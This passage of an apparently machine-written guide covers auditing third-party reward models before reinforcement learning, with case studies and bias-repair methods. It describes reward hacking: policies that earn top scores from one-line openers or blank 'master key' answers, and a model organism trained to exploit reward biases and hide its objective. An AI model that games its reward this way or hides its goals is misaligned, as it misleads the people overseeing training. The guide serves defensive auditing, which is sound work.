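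The gap between the implied and actual win rates gives an earlier hint, growing from 9 points at step 50 to 20 at step 150, when the judge's verdicts still show an improvement. A gap that is wide from the start may just mean that the reward model's scale is off, so the auditor should watch whether it widens.

The team should write its stopping rules before the run, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. For this trial they could be:

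- Stop when the judge's win rate has been below its best for two checkpoints in a row and the total drop is at least seven points.
- Stop when factual accuracy is five points below where it started.
- Pause and read the answers when a phrase that was rare at the start appears in a fifth of them.
- Otherwise, stop at the length planned for the real run.

Under the first rule, the team would stop this trial at step 250 and go back to choose a checkpoint. Steps 100 and 150 are tied on quality, but step 100 is the better choice because far fewer of its answers have headings and this company wants plain text. The team should test that checkpoint again on fresh prompts, because picking the best of several noisy results makes the winner look better than it is.

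The last rule also limits what a clean trial can prove. If the trial lasts 100 steps and the real run lasts 600, the team has no evidence about the last 500. It should either make the trial longer or keep the same checks and stopping rules in the real run.

### Predicting hacking without a trial

Trial runs are expensive, so a reliable forecast would be valuable. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a simulator that predicts when at least half of a policy's answers will involve reward hacking. It learns from a few small runs how often each prompt leads to correct, hacked or other answers, and how giving a reward for one answer changes the others. Using ten runs of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, it forecast runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans. The typical error in timing was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real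 runs of each plan. Its ranking of the plans from earliest to latest hacking had a correlation of 0.85 with the real order.

None of these experiments used a learned reward model. The policies solved programming problems, the reward came from running tests, and hacking meant exploiting one of two known loopholes in those tests, so a program could label every answer as hacked or not. With a borrowed reward model, the team usually doesn't know what the hack will look like until a run has produced it. For example, nobody could have known in advance to tell the simulator to count the word "galactic". A team that has already found a hack could label it and try the same method, but that would be a new experiment. SimHack also needs earlier runs on the same prompts. These took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method saves compute only for a team comparing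 several plans.

Some of Deng and colleagues' findings may still help in planning a trial. A policy that hacked more often at the start did not always reach the halfway point sooner. Hacking happened earlier when more answers were sampled per prompt or when easy prompts came first. A trial with fewer answers per prompt than the real run could therefore make the reward model look safer than it is. Repeated runs of the same plan also reached the halfway point at different times, so a team that gets one clean trial should repeat it with a different random seed.

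## Cases in which a borrowed reward model misled training

### Process reward models for mathematics

Skywork and Alibaba's Qwen team have released process reward models for mathematics. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models under increasing pressure in *Reward Under Attack*, a study led from the University of California, Berkeley. To score a whole solution, they used the last step's score for Skywork's models, which estimate the chance of eventual success, and the lowest score of any step for Qwen's model, which looks for the first mistake.

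The tests had three tiers:

1. GPT-4o edited existing solutions in eight ways. Four kept the reasoning intact, for example by rephrasing it or adding words. The other four damaged it or separated it from its question, for example by inserting a false assumption. Only the second group should lower the score much.
2. A search that uses the reward model's gradients, and so needs its weights, looked for up to 100 tokens that raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. The researchers then added the same tokens to eight solutions to other problems.
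3. A policy trained with the process reward model as its only reward, while the researchers tracked how many final answers were correct.

The two larger models passed the style tests in the first tier. Rephrasing and padding nearly always changed their scores by less than 0.1. They were less consistent about bad reasoning. A false assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average but Skywork's by only 0.15.

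For the third tier, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The table compares the second and third tiers.

| Process reward model | Score on flawed solutions | With 100 added tokens | Reward in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.92 | Above 0.8 | 4% at most |
| Skywork 7B | 0.32 | 0.38 | Not trained | – |
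| Qwen 7B | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0% |

With Skywork's model, the policy learnt to write elaborate but wrong solutions. With Qwen's, it stopped solving problems and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistakes, and because the lowest-scoring step sets the overall score, adding more steps could lower the score but not raise it. The paper's summary reports rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%, although its detailed results say only that the reward from Skywork's model was above 0.8.

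Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition to find out how much of Skywork's reward came from style. Training had raised the policy's average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing cut the average to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because rephrasing also preserves wrong mathematics.

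The policy was small and the problems were hard. The 2024 competition had 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3% or 4% means about one correct answer. GRPO was therefore mostly comparing wrong answers with each other. A stronger policy might have learnt something useful on easier problems. Even so, giving a perfect score to an answer with no mathematics in it is a fault in the reward model.

An auditor could have found Qwen's flaw by scoring that one sentence. The gradient search would have falsely reassured the auditor, because Qwen's model resisted it best but failed within 100 training steps. For Skywork's model, the search did give a warning. Best-of-N with a program checking the final answers would probably have given another, without access to the model's weights. The style tests are weaker evidence about the Skywork run than they seem, because the team ran them on the 7B model but trained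 with the 1.5B one.

### A judge that accepted empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar failure by accident, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their reward model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model prompted to act as a judge. It received a question, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and replied "yes" if the final answers matched. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions.

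The team noticed the problem when the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its divergence from the starting model rose sharply. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's answers consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and another 3% consisted only of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers as correct.

The team then collected ten "master keys", including openers like these, punctuation marks and a single blank space, and tried them on a dozen judges with five sets of questions. They also had people check 500 ordinary answers and measured how well each judge agreed with the human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

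| Judge | Master keys accepted, average | Highest rate for one key | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |

The large Qwen judge agreed with people more than the small one did, yet it accepted empty answers five times as often. The agreement test did not reveal this flaw because ordinary responses nearly always contain an answer to check.

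Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. When the question was removed from the prompt, the large judge's acceptance rate on school maths problems fell from 87.6% to zero, which supports this explanation. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts made the maths result worse, raising the acceptance rate to 95.5%.

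Testing the reward model on empty answers takes almost no effort and would have revealed this problem before training. The auditor should include a blank answer, single punctuation marks, and the policy's most common opening sentences, all tested with the exact prompt planned for training.

### Judges checked for agreement before training

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) used a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was also the starting policy. The policy had to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. The judge compared the prediction with the line a person had written, and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and one for including all the information.

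The judge's score rose to about 1.8 when the policy reasoned before answering and to about 1.4 when it didn't. But the policy's average log-probability for the real lines fell from −3.56 to −10.2 with reasoning and to −4.4 without. Two people compared predictions with the real lines in 100 conversations per model. They preferred the untrained policy's line 36.5% of the time and never preferred a line from either trained version.

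The trained policies wrote long, overly polite replies. During development, the team also saw policies repeat earlier lines word for word and offer several possible replies in brackets. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these exploits, but the policy learned others.

Both the scoring criteria and the judge were at fault. A reply that covers several possibilities may include more of the information in the real line, even though nobody talks like that. The judge was also weak, since the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5.

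The team had checked the judge beforehand. Claude's scores for the two criteria had correlations above 0.5 with human ratings on 50 examples, and the small judge's scores had correlations above 0.5 with Claude's on 100 examples. This is only weak evidence that the small judge agreed with humans. If A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Comparing the judge's scores for plain and padded versions of the same replies would have been a better test, since padding was the main exploit.

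In another study, agreement measured before training did predict which judge would cause problems. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that score answers to medical and science questions against a rubric. It first measured how often each judge agreed with the majority of a reference panel on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini agreed 76% to 82% of the time, and the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time.

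When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. The policy trained with it peaked at step 200, whereas the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint. Two judges are too few to establish what level of agreement is enough. High agreement also doesn't rule out a severe flaw, as the large Qwen judge in the master-key case shows.

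*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable checkers, uses "plateau" for runs in which the reward rises while true quality stalls, like the GPT-4o-mini one, and "divergence" for runs in which true quality falls, as in the dialogue study. A plateau mostly wastes computing time, whereas a team has to go back to an earlier checkpoint after a divergence.

### Where borrowing helped

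Amazon's recipe is one example of successful borrowing. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes another, in which a borrowed model was used for a narrower task. Programs that check maths answers against a reference rarely accept a wrong answer, but the programs studied rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of format. For example, a program may not recognise "180 minutes" as the same answer as "3 hours". The team therefore used an unmodified DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck every rejected answer.

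They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Average accuracy on six maths tests was 57.3% with the second opinion and 55.0% with the program alone. No test score was lower with the second opinion, but training took about 26% longer. To watch for reward hacking, they compared the rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers.

*Checking the Checkers* then describes an attempt to improve the borrowed model by fine-tuning it to check answers. Among the answers that the program had rejected, the fine-tuned model recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its acceptances were more often right. In training, however, the policy learnt to exploit the model, and the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6%. The reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts at around step 450, so a 400-step trial would have missed the problem.

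The unmodified model's success doesn't prove that it was robust, because the policy may not have found the flaw during this run. Huang and colleagues tried empty characters and garbled text on a range of checkers and easily fooled all those that write out their reasoning, fine-tuned or not. The program that ran before the checker offered no protection, because it passed on everything it rejected, including nonsense. Checkers that give a direct verdict resisted these tricks much better, and a training run with one of them showed no reward hacking.

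### Image generators

Teams that train image generators also borrow reward models, and the damage is often easy to see. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the small generator Janus-Pro-1B with HPS, a scorer other researchers had trained on people's choices between images. The HPS score and a separate beauty score rose, but measures of whether the image matched the prompt fell. After about 1,200 steps, the scores began to collapse.

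The researchers looked at the images and found garish colours, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Training with other borrowed rewards, including an object detector, also produced distorted objects. Combining the detector with HPS made training more stable but didn't solve the problem.

The team then collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one distorted image for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is no better than guessing. Two other scorers scored the distorted image higher about 60% of the time. This test needs no training run, so an auditor could have done it before training. However, the team chose the defect after seeing the failures, and an auditor would have had to anticipate it.

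Training with HPS still raised the generator's scores on WISE, a benchmark for image generators, from 0.28 to 0.36 overall and from 0.36 to 0.45 for realism. Either the generator improved in some ways and got worse in others, or the benchmark also fails to penalize distorted limbs.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw the same garish colours when they used HPS with a different kind of generator. Two teams got a similar fault with different generators, so the scorer is the likely source. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

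*Pref-GRPO* attributes the failure partly to GRPO, which enlarges the tiny gaps between nearly equal scores. Comparing the spread of scores with the noise would reveal this risk. But random noise alone wouldn't push every image toward the same style, so the scorers must also have consistently rated that style higher.

Changing the reward model may reduce reward hacking. *HPSv3* (2025) reports less of it with a newer version of HPS than with three older reward models under the same training algorithm, though the newer version's developers ran that comparison themselves.

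### Borrowed models that label data

A borrowed reward model can also mislead training even when it is used only to label preference pairs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares models used this way. The researchers sampled two answers to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had different models pick the better one, and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. InFoBench measures how well a model meets varied requirements, while IFEval uses programs to check exact ones, such as a word limit.

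| Source of the labels | InFoBench | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 82.0 | 68.0 | 75.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 76.1 | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with a checklist for each prompt | 84.1 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

With either borrowed reward model, the policy got better at varied requirements and worse at exact ones. Skywork's labels also raised the AlpacaEval score much more than the checklists did, so a team that looked only at general chat would have been pleased with them.

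With Skywork's labels, the strict IFEval score fell by 4.5 points while the loose score rose slightly. The loose version ignores some surface details, such as asterisks for bold text and an extra opening or closing line, so the policy had probably learnt to add formatting or pleasantries that broke the instructions. Testing the reward model for formatting bias and on precise instructions is the obvious way to catch this before training.

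The Qwen judge's labels lowered the strict score by almost as much, so the reward models weren't solely responsible. The researchers were promoting the checklist method, which did best in this table, and didn't set out to evaluate Skywork or ArmoRM.

Preference labels can also change the length of a policy's answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a policy trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on choices made by a rule that used only the size of the model behind each answer. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o favoured longer answers. Counting how often it chose the longer answer would have tested this before training.

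Removing the obvious examples from a reward model's training data may not be enough to prevent such drift. Zhang and colleagues, who planted preferences for lists and bold text with very little data, used their reward models to label a Llama policy's answers for DPO training. DPO amplified the planted preferences, but the policy also used more formatting when it was trained with the reward model that had no planted preference.

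### Experiments and accidents

Most of these cases, including the RewardBench 2 runs with mismatched lineages, are experiments. The Berkeley team was looking for failures, the image researchers were studying reward hacking, and the dialogue and checklist studies compared training methods. These experiments show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

Published cases are rare. Two examples are the master-key collapse and Amazon's run on diverse prompts, where the reward rose while scientific reasoning got worse. Both teams noticed the problem during development. There seems to be no published account of a borrowed reward model damaging a released product. That is weak evidence of safety, because teams seldom write about runs they abandon, and a company may never trace odd behavior in its product back to a reward model.

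The best-documented accidents in released products involve OpenAI's own rewards, not borrowed ones. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

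The model did well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The most direct check on the new reward would have been to use it to score answers that agree with a user's false claim.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward used to train a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

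To find the cause, the company compared the rewards for answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had also spread to answers without that personality, and many examples of it had ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5, which began training before anyone found the cause.

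A team with a borrowed reward model could make the same comparison, because it requires only saved answers and their scores. The team would first have to notice the word, which is a reason to log newly common words throughout training. Like OpenAI, it could also remove the faulty reward and filter its own data, but without the reward model's training data it may never learn where the preference came from.

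### A policy trained to look for biases

In the cases above, the policy discovered by accident what the reward model favoured. Anthropic built a model that deliberately exploits reward biases, so that researchers could practise uncovering a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

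Researchers first trained a language model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations. They then used DPO to favour answers that exploited more of these biases, but left five out of this stage. The model also became more likely to exploit those five, which it had only read about. Finally, they trained the model to hide its objective, after which it almost never admitted to having that objective under automated questioning.

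The team scored the answers with a classifier that counted the biases, not with a real reward model, and intended the outcome from the start. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a policy. It does show that a policy can exploit biases beyond those it was rewarded for exploiting. If that happened with a borrowed reward model, a team that tracked only the habits rewarded in its trial run would miss the others.

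## Deciding whether to reject, repair or restrict the model

Any careful audit will find faults, so finding one is not enough reason to reject a reward model. The decision depends on how the team will use the scores, how large each bias is, whether training would amplify it, and whether anyone would notice it growing.

The auditor can judge the size of a bias by dividing the average bonus for the feature by the standard deviation of scores among the policy's own answers to one prompt. A bonus of 0.9 points matters if those answers typically differ by 1.5 points, but hardly matters if they differ by 10. GRPO divides by the same standard deviation, so the result also shows roughly how hard each update pushes the policy towards the feature.

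Training most readily amplifies a feature that the policy already produces sometimes and can add to almost any answer, such as headings. If the reward model prefers text that the policy never writes, that preference may stay harmless throughout a short run.

These considerations suggest four rules:

- Reject the model if its accuracy on the policy's own answers is close to guessing, if nobody can confirm which weights the team has, or if there is real evidence of tampering.
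- Restrict it to filtering or best-of-N if training would amplify a serious bias that the team can't cheaply monitor.
- Repair it if the bias is serious but specific and the team has the weights, then repeat the tests.
- Accept it, with monitoring, if the remaining biases are small or a program can detect and penalise them.

The cut-offs depend on the product. A bonus of 0.3 standard deviations may be tolerable for bold text but not for leaving out safety warnings.

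### From an audit table to a verdict

Here are invented results for the company that wants an assistant to answer employees' questions about its policies. Scores for responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Feature | Bonus | Bonus ÷ 1.5 | Would training amplify it? | Can the team watch for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 0.90 | 0.6 | Yes: from 12% to 96% of answers in the trial | Yes, with a program |
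| Invented details about a policy | 1.20 | 0.8 | Probably: they make an answer look complete | Only by checking the policy documents |
| Missing caveats | 0.45 | 0.3 | Probably: leaving words out is easy | Partly, with a second judge |
| Extra length | 0.15 | 0.1 | Slightly | Yes, with a program |

The reward model gives headings a large bonus, but a program can discard any answer that contains them before the model scores it. A word limit can deal with length in the same way. The invented details are the main obstacle to using the model, because they earn the largest bonus and nobody can check them automatically. Factual accuracy also fell from 71% to 64% during the trial, which fits a policy that has learnt to make things up.

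The company should therefore not use this model for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N is safer, but N should be small. If 1% of the policy's answers contain an invented detail, a set of 16 answers has a 15% chance of including at least one such answer, and the reward model might pick it whenever one appears. With four answers, the chance is 4%. The verdict could read: "Approved for best-of-4 among answers that pass the format check, with a second judge checking caveats. Not approved for reinforcement learning unless a repair removes the preference for invented details and a new trial confirms it."

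A team training a fiction-writing assistant could reach the opposite verdict from the same table, because it wants invented details.

### Removing a bias direction

A team that has the weights can sometimes repair a finished reward model without retraining it. A typical scalar reward model calculates its score as *r* = *w*·*h* + *b*, a weighted sum of the numbers in its final internal state, *h*, plus a constant. If one direction in the space of these internal states mostly tracks response length, the team can delete it. Fein and colleagues do this in three steps.

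First, they run the reward model on examples with and without the feature, such as long and short correct solutions to the same maths problems. The difference between the two average states, scaled to length 1, is the bias direction:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}} \rVert}$$

Next, they subtract the part of each answer's state that lies along this direction, where α sets the strength and a value of 1 removes it completely:

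$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Finally, they recompute the score from the new state, which gives

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$$

Suppose *h* has only two numbers, with weights 0.5 and 1, and the first tracks length. A long answer with *h* = (3, 4) scores 5.5, and a short one with *h* = (1, 4.5) scores 5.0. Without the length number, they score 4.0 and 4.5, so the short answer ranks higher.

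The repair worked well on the maths test in which wordy correct solutions compete with wrong ones. Accuracy on the wordy solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for Ai2's model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork's Qwen-8B model. Both models' accuracy on short solutions barely changed. Skywork's Llama model gained only two points. Removing a direction for hedging also worked. Before the removal, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 9 to 31 points. Afterwards, the average change was less than 4 points in either direction.

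On RewardBench 2, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for the old DeBERTa model. This is the most dramatic result, but it has little practical use because that model barely beats guessing on the benchmark. For the four newer models, the correlation rose slightly, for example from 0.267 to 0.305 for Skywork's Llama model. The researchers expected this because those models had been penalising very long answers.

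Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to about 69.3% after the repair. The researchers' statistical test counted any loss below five points as acceptable, but five points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The small measured loss is therefore more reassuring than the passing test result.

The gains were smaller when the repaired models picked the best of 64 answers. For general requests, four repaired models made better picks than the originals by a few points, but Ai2's repaired model won only 46.2% of comparisons. For maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because of DeBERTa. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

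The method failed on sycophancy. After the team removed a direction for agreeing with the user, Ai2's model agreed with users who were wrong on maths questions more often than before (88.7%, up from 75.6%). When the model had been wrong and the user suggested the correct answer, it switched only 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%. Skywork's Qwen-8B model agreed with wrong users less often, but it also accepted corrections less often. The direction seems to represent agreement in general, so removing it also removes agreement with users who are right.

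A repair can also change the scale of the scores. Removing several directions from Skywork's Qwen-8B model shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 10.7 to 5.5. Lamparth and colleagues point out that halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. After a repair, the team should measure the spread of the scores again and adjust the penalty, unless its algorithm rescales rewards as GRPO does.

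### CIRM and BiasReducer

CIRM, by Shinoda and colleagues, finds individual neurons throughout the network whose activity correlates most strongly with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. It then fixes these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values, so their activity is the same for every answer.

CIRM does little harm, partly because it has little effect. On RewardBench pairs where the shorter answer was better, CIRM raised the accuracy of FsfairX only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, CIRM raised the accuracy of a small GRM model by 1.9 points but lowered that of FsfairX by 0.8 points.

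The results were better when the repaired models labelled training pairs for DPO. Repairing GRM raised a Llama policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 37.5% to 41.9%, although the policy's answers did not get shorter. For a Gemma policy, the same repair raised this win rate by only 0.4 points and lowered the ordinary win rate by 0.6 points.

BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, edits only the weights of the output layer. It trains a small encoder to recognise named features, including length, confidence and sycophancy, in the reward model's internal state. For each feature, it finds the direction *C* in which that state varies with the feature, and reduces the weights along it:

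$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

For the same direction and strength, this edit gives the same scores as the method of Fein and colleagues, because removing the direction from the state is equivalent to removing it from the weights. BiasReducer's main addition is a way to choose the edits. It sets the strength for each feature by limiting how much accuracy may fall on held-out preference pairs. For a new dataset, it favours features that strongly affect the rewards and whose edits change the scores most. Choosing features this way requires no preference labels, and a sample of 200 answers per subset led to the same choice as the full dataset 97% of the time.

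| Test | Original accuracy | After retraining with extra data | After several BiasReducer edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena votes that conflict with style | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

These averages over five reward models are much better than CIRM's results, but in all three tests superficial features favor the worse answer, so the tests can't measure how much the edits hurt the models when good style and good content go together. Even after repair, the models were right on only about half of the Arena pairs.

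The training results are more persuasive. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO, using the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. With the original, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited version, they averaged 285 words, and Claude rated their quality higher (4.53 out of 10, against 4.29). The Llama policy's quality was the same with both versions. Claude also rated both policies less sycophantic after training with the edited model. A team should check that such a policy still agrees with users who are right, given what happened when Fein and colleagues removed agreement.

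### Does the pressure move elsewhere?

Fixing one bias can leave the policy free to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They classify repairs by comparing policies trained before and after the repair:

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
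| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one. In their example, the same repair to the same reward model improves two starting policies and harms two others. The results on the test set are identical in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every test answer. Removing a length bonus, for instance, lowers quality if a policy's longer answers tend to be its better ones, because the bonus was helping by accident.

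The proof doesn't show that pressure moves onto another bias, because the definition counts any change in another unwanted feature, and in this example that feature becomes less common. The evidence for harmful substitution comes from the length-penalty experiment with Skywork's Llama reward model. With the strongest penalty, eight points per 100 tokens, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%.

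That accuracy figure has a wide margin of error, from 29% to 52%, because the team did only four training runs per setting. They also didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, so the penalty may have harmed accuracy in another way.

The same team also tested a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Over all answers to general requests, the average correlation between reward and length, ignoring sign, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But it rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among answers to the same prompt, which best-of-N compares. On maths problems, the accuracy of Ai2's model in best-of-64 fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A team should therefore measure the effect of any repair among answers to the same prompt.

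Developers of repairs can fairly reply that the clearest case of substitution involved a penalty added to the reward, not an edit inside the reward model. Direction removal still improved best-of-N for four of five models in the retest, and BiasReducer reduced verbosity and sycophancy together without lowering quality. A repair with a harmless side effect may also be worth having. But none of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Three of these researchers also worked on direction removal, so this is partly a criticism of their own method.

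To check a repair, the team can compare the original and repaired reward models using best-of-N sampling or a short training run. It should use at least two starting policies of different lineages and measure quality, length, confidence and agreement with the user in each case. If quality falls, the team can try weaker versions of the repair. If a weaker version helps, the full repair was too strong. If none helps, the feature it targeted was probably carrying useful information.

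### Restricting how training uses the scores

Teams without access to the weights can still limit how training uses the scores. These limits are also useful for repaired models, since no repair removes every fault.

A **length penalty** shortens answers, but it lowers the score as much for a necessary caveat as for padding, and it doesn't correct other biases. When Shinoda and colleagues added a length penalty to GRM's scores and used the adjusted scores to label training pairs, the Llama policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, but its ordinary win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%.

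**Bounded rewards** limit how much the policy can gain from an extreme score. Fu and colleagues set the reward to the Bradley–Terry probability that an answer beats a reference answer from the starting policy. If the reference scores 2, answers scoring 4 and 12 get rewards of 0.88 and almost 1, so an eight-point difference in score becomes a 0.12 difference in reward.

In their PPO experiment, the policy trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 70.8% against the starting policy, compared with 0.1% for a policy trained on raw rewards. Rescaling rewards between the lowest and highest seen so far gave 67.0%. Clipping them to within one standard deviation of the average gave 0%, perhaps because the limits rose with the average. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which doesn't have a separate reward-predicting network that extreme scores could destabilise.

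Bounding doesn't change the order of the scores, so a worse answer that scored higher still gets the larger reward. It also needs a sensible scale, because if scores were ten points apart, nearly every reward would be close to 0 or 1, and the policy would learn little from comparing two good answers.

**Several reward models together** help if they make different mistakes. If *k* models have errors of equal variance and every two errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores leaves this share of the error variance:

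$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

Averaging the scores of three equally noisy reward models leaves a third of the error variance of a single model if their errors are independent, but 87% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. ArmoRM, Skywork's first models and INF-ORM would therefore be a poor combination, since their training labels overlap. The scores also need a common scale before averaging, or the model with the largest numbers will dominate the result. Averaging the models' weights instead gave a win rate of 60.7% in an experiment by Fu and colleagues, but this requires models with the same architecture, which rules out most combinations of third-party models.

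A **limit on divergence from the starting policy** discourages strange text but not common habits. In the invented trial, the share of answers with headings rose from 12% to 96%, which requires a divergence of only about 1.9 nats, roughly the same as best-of-16 sampling. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also prevent much of the improvement the team wants. Exploiting heavy-tailed errors can require even less divergence.

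**Filtering and best-of-N** avoid the feedback loop of reinforcement learning but still pass on the reward model's biases. If the model scores confident answers higher, the filtered dataset will contain more of them, and a policy trained on it may learn the same tone.

### What retraining would cost

Training a reward model from a published recipe, using the team's own base model, often takes little computing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so training a model with 8 billion parameters on 80,000 pairs of about 1,700 tokens each takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about four and a half hours. Even several attempts could take less computing than one reinforcement learning run.

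People's time is likely to cost more, because someone has to label the extra pairs from the team's own policy, and the new reward model needs its own bias tests and trial run. Retraining also doesn't guarantee less bias, since the new model learns from the same published labels. In the BiasReducer comparison, further training with data designed to reduce bias helped less on average than editing did.

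Removing a direction needs only a few hundred examples and no training, so it makes sense to try it first for a simple bias like length. Retraining is the better choice if the reward model is a poor match for the policy or has many biases. Even if Skywork released the data behind its second generation, training on 26 million pairs would take nearly 1,500 hours by the same calculation.

### The audit report and what to monitor

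The report should let someone else repeat the audit and understand the decision. It should record:

- the exact version and checksum of the reward model, with its chat template, numerical precision and batch size
- the starting policy, the source of the prompts and who labelled the answers
- every feature tested, including those with no detectable effect, with margins of error and the smallest effect the test could reliably find
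- any repair, its strength, and the mean and spread of the scores before and after
- the approved uses, the largest permitted N or longest permitted run, and the stopping rules
- who made the decision and which known faults they accepted

During training, the team should continue the checkpoint log from the trial run. If it bounds or penalises the reward, it should also log the raw score, because the bounded reward can stay flat while the raw score is still climbing. It should count how many groups of answers receive almost identical rewards, since GRPO would amplify the noise in those rewards. It should also track features that the repair didn't target, and save a sample of answers with their scores so that it can later trace odd behaviour to its source.

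One person should have the authority to stop the run. Otherwise, a warning may lead only to a discussion while training continues.

A later change can invalidate part of the audit:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New starting policy, even from the same family | Tests on the policy's own answers, best-of-N and a short trial |
| New subject, language or group of users | The same tests, plus the relevant bias tests and the search for unlisted biases |
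| New reward model version, or a new rubric for a generative judge | The whole audit |
| Weaker penalty, longer answers or a different training algorithm | The trial run |
| New software or numerical precision | The published example, a benchmark and the noise check |

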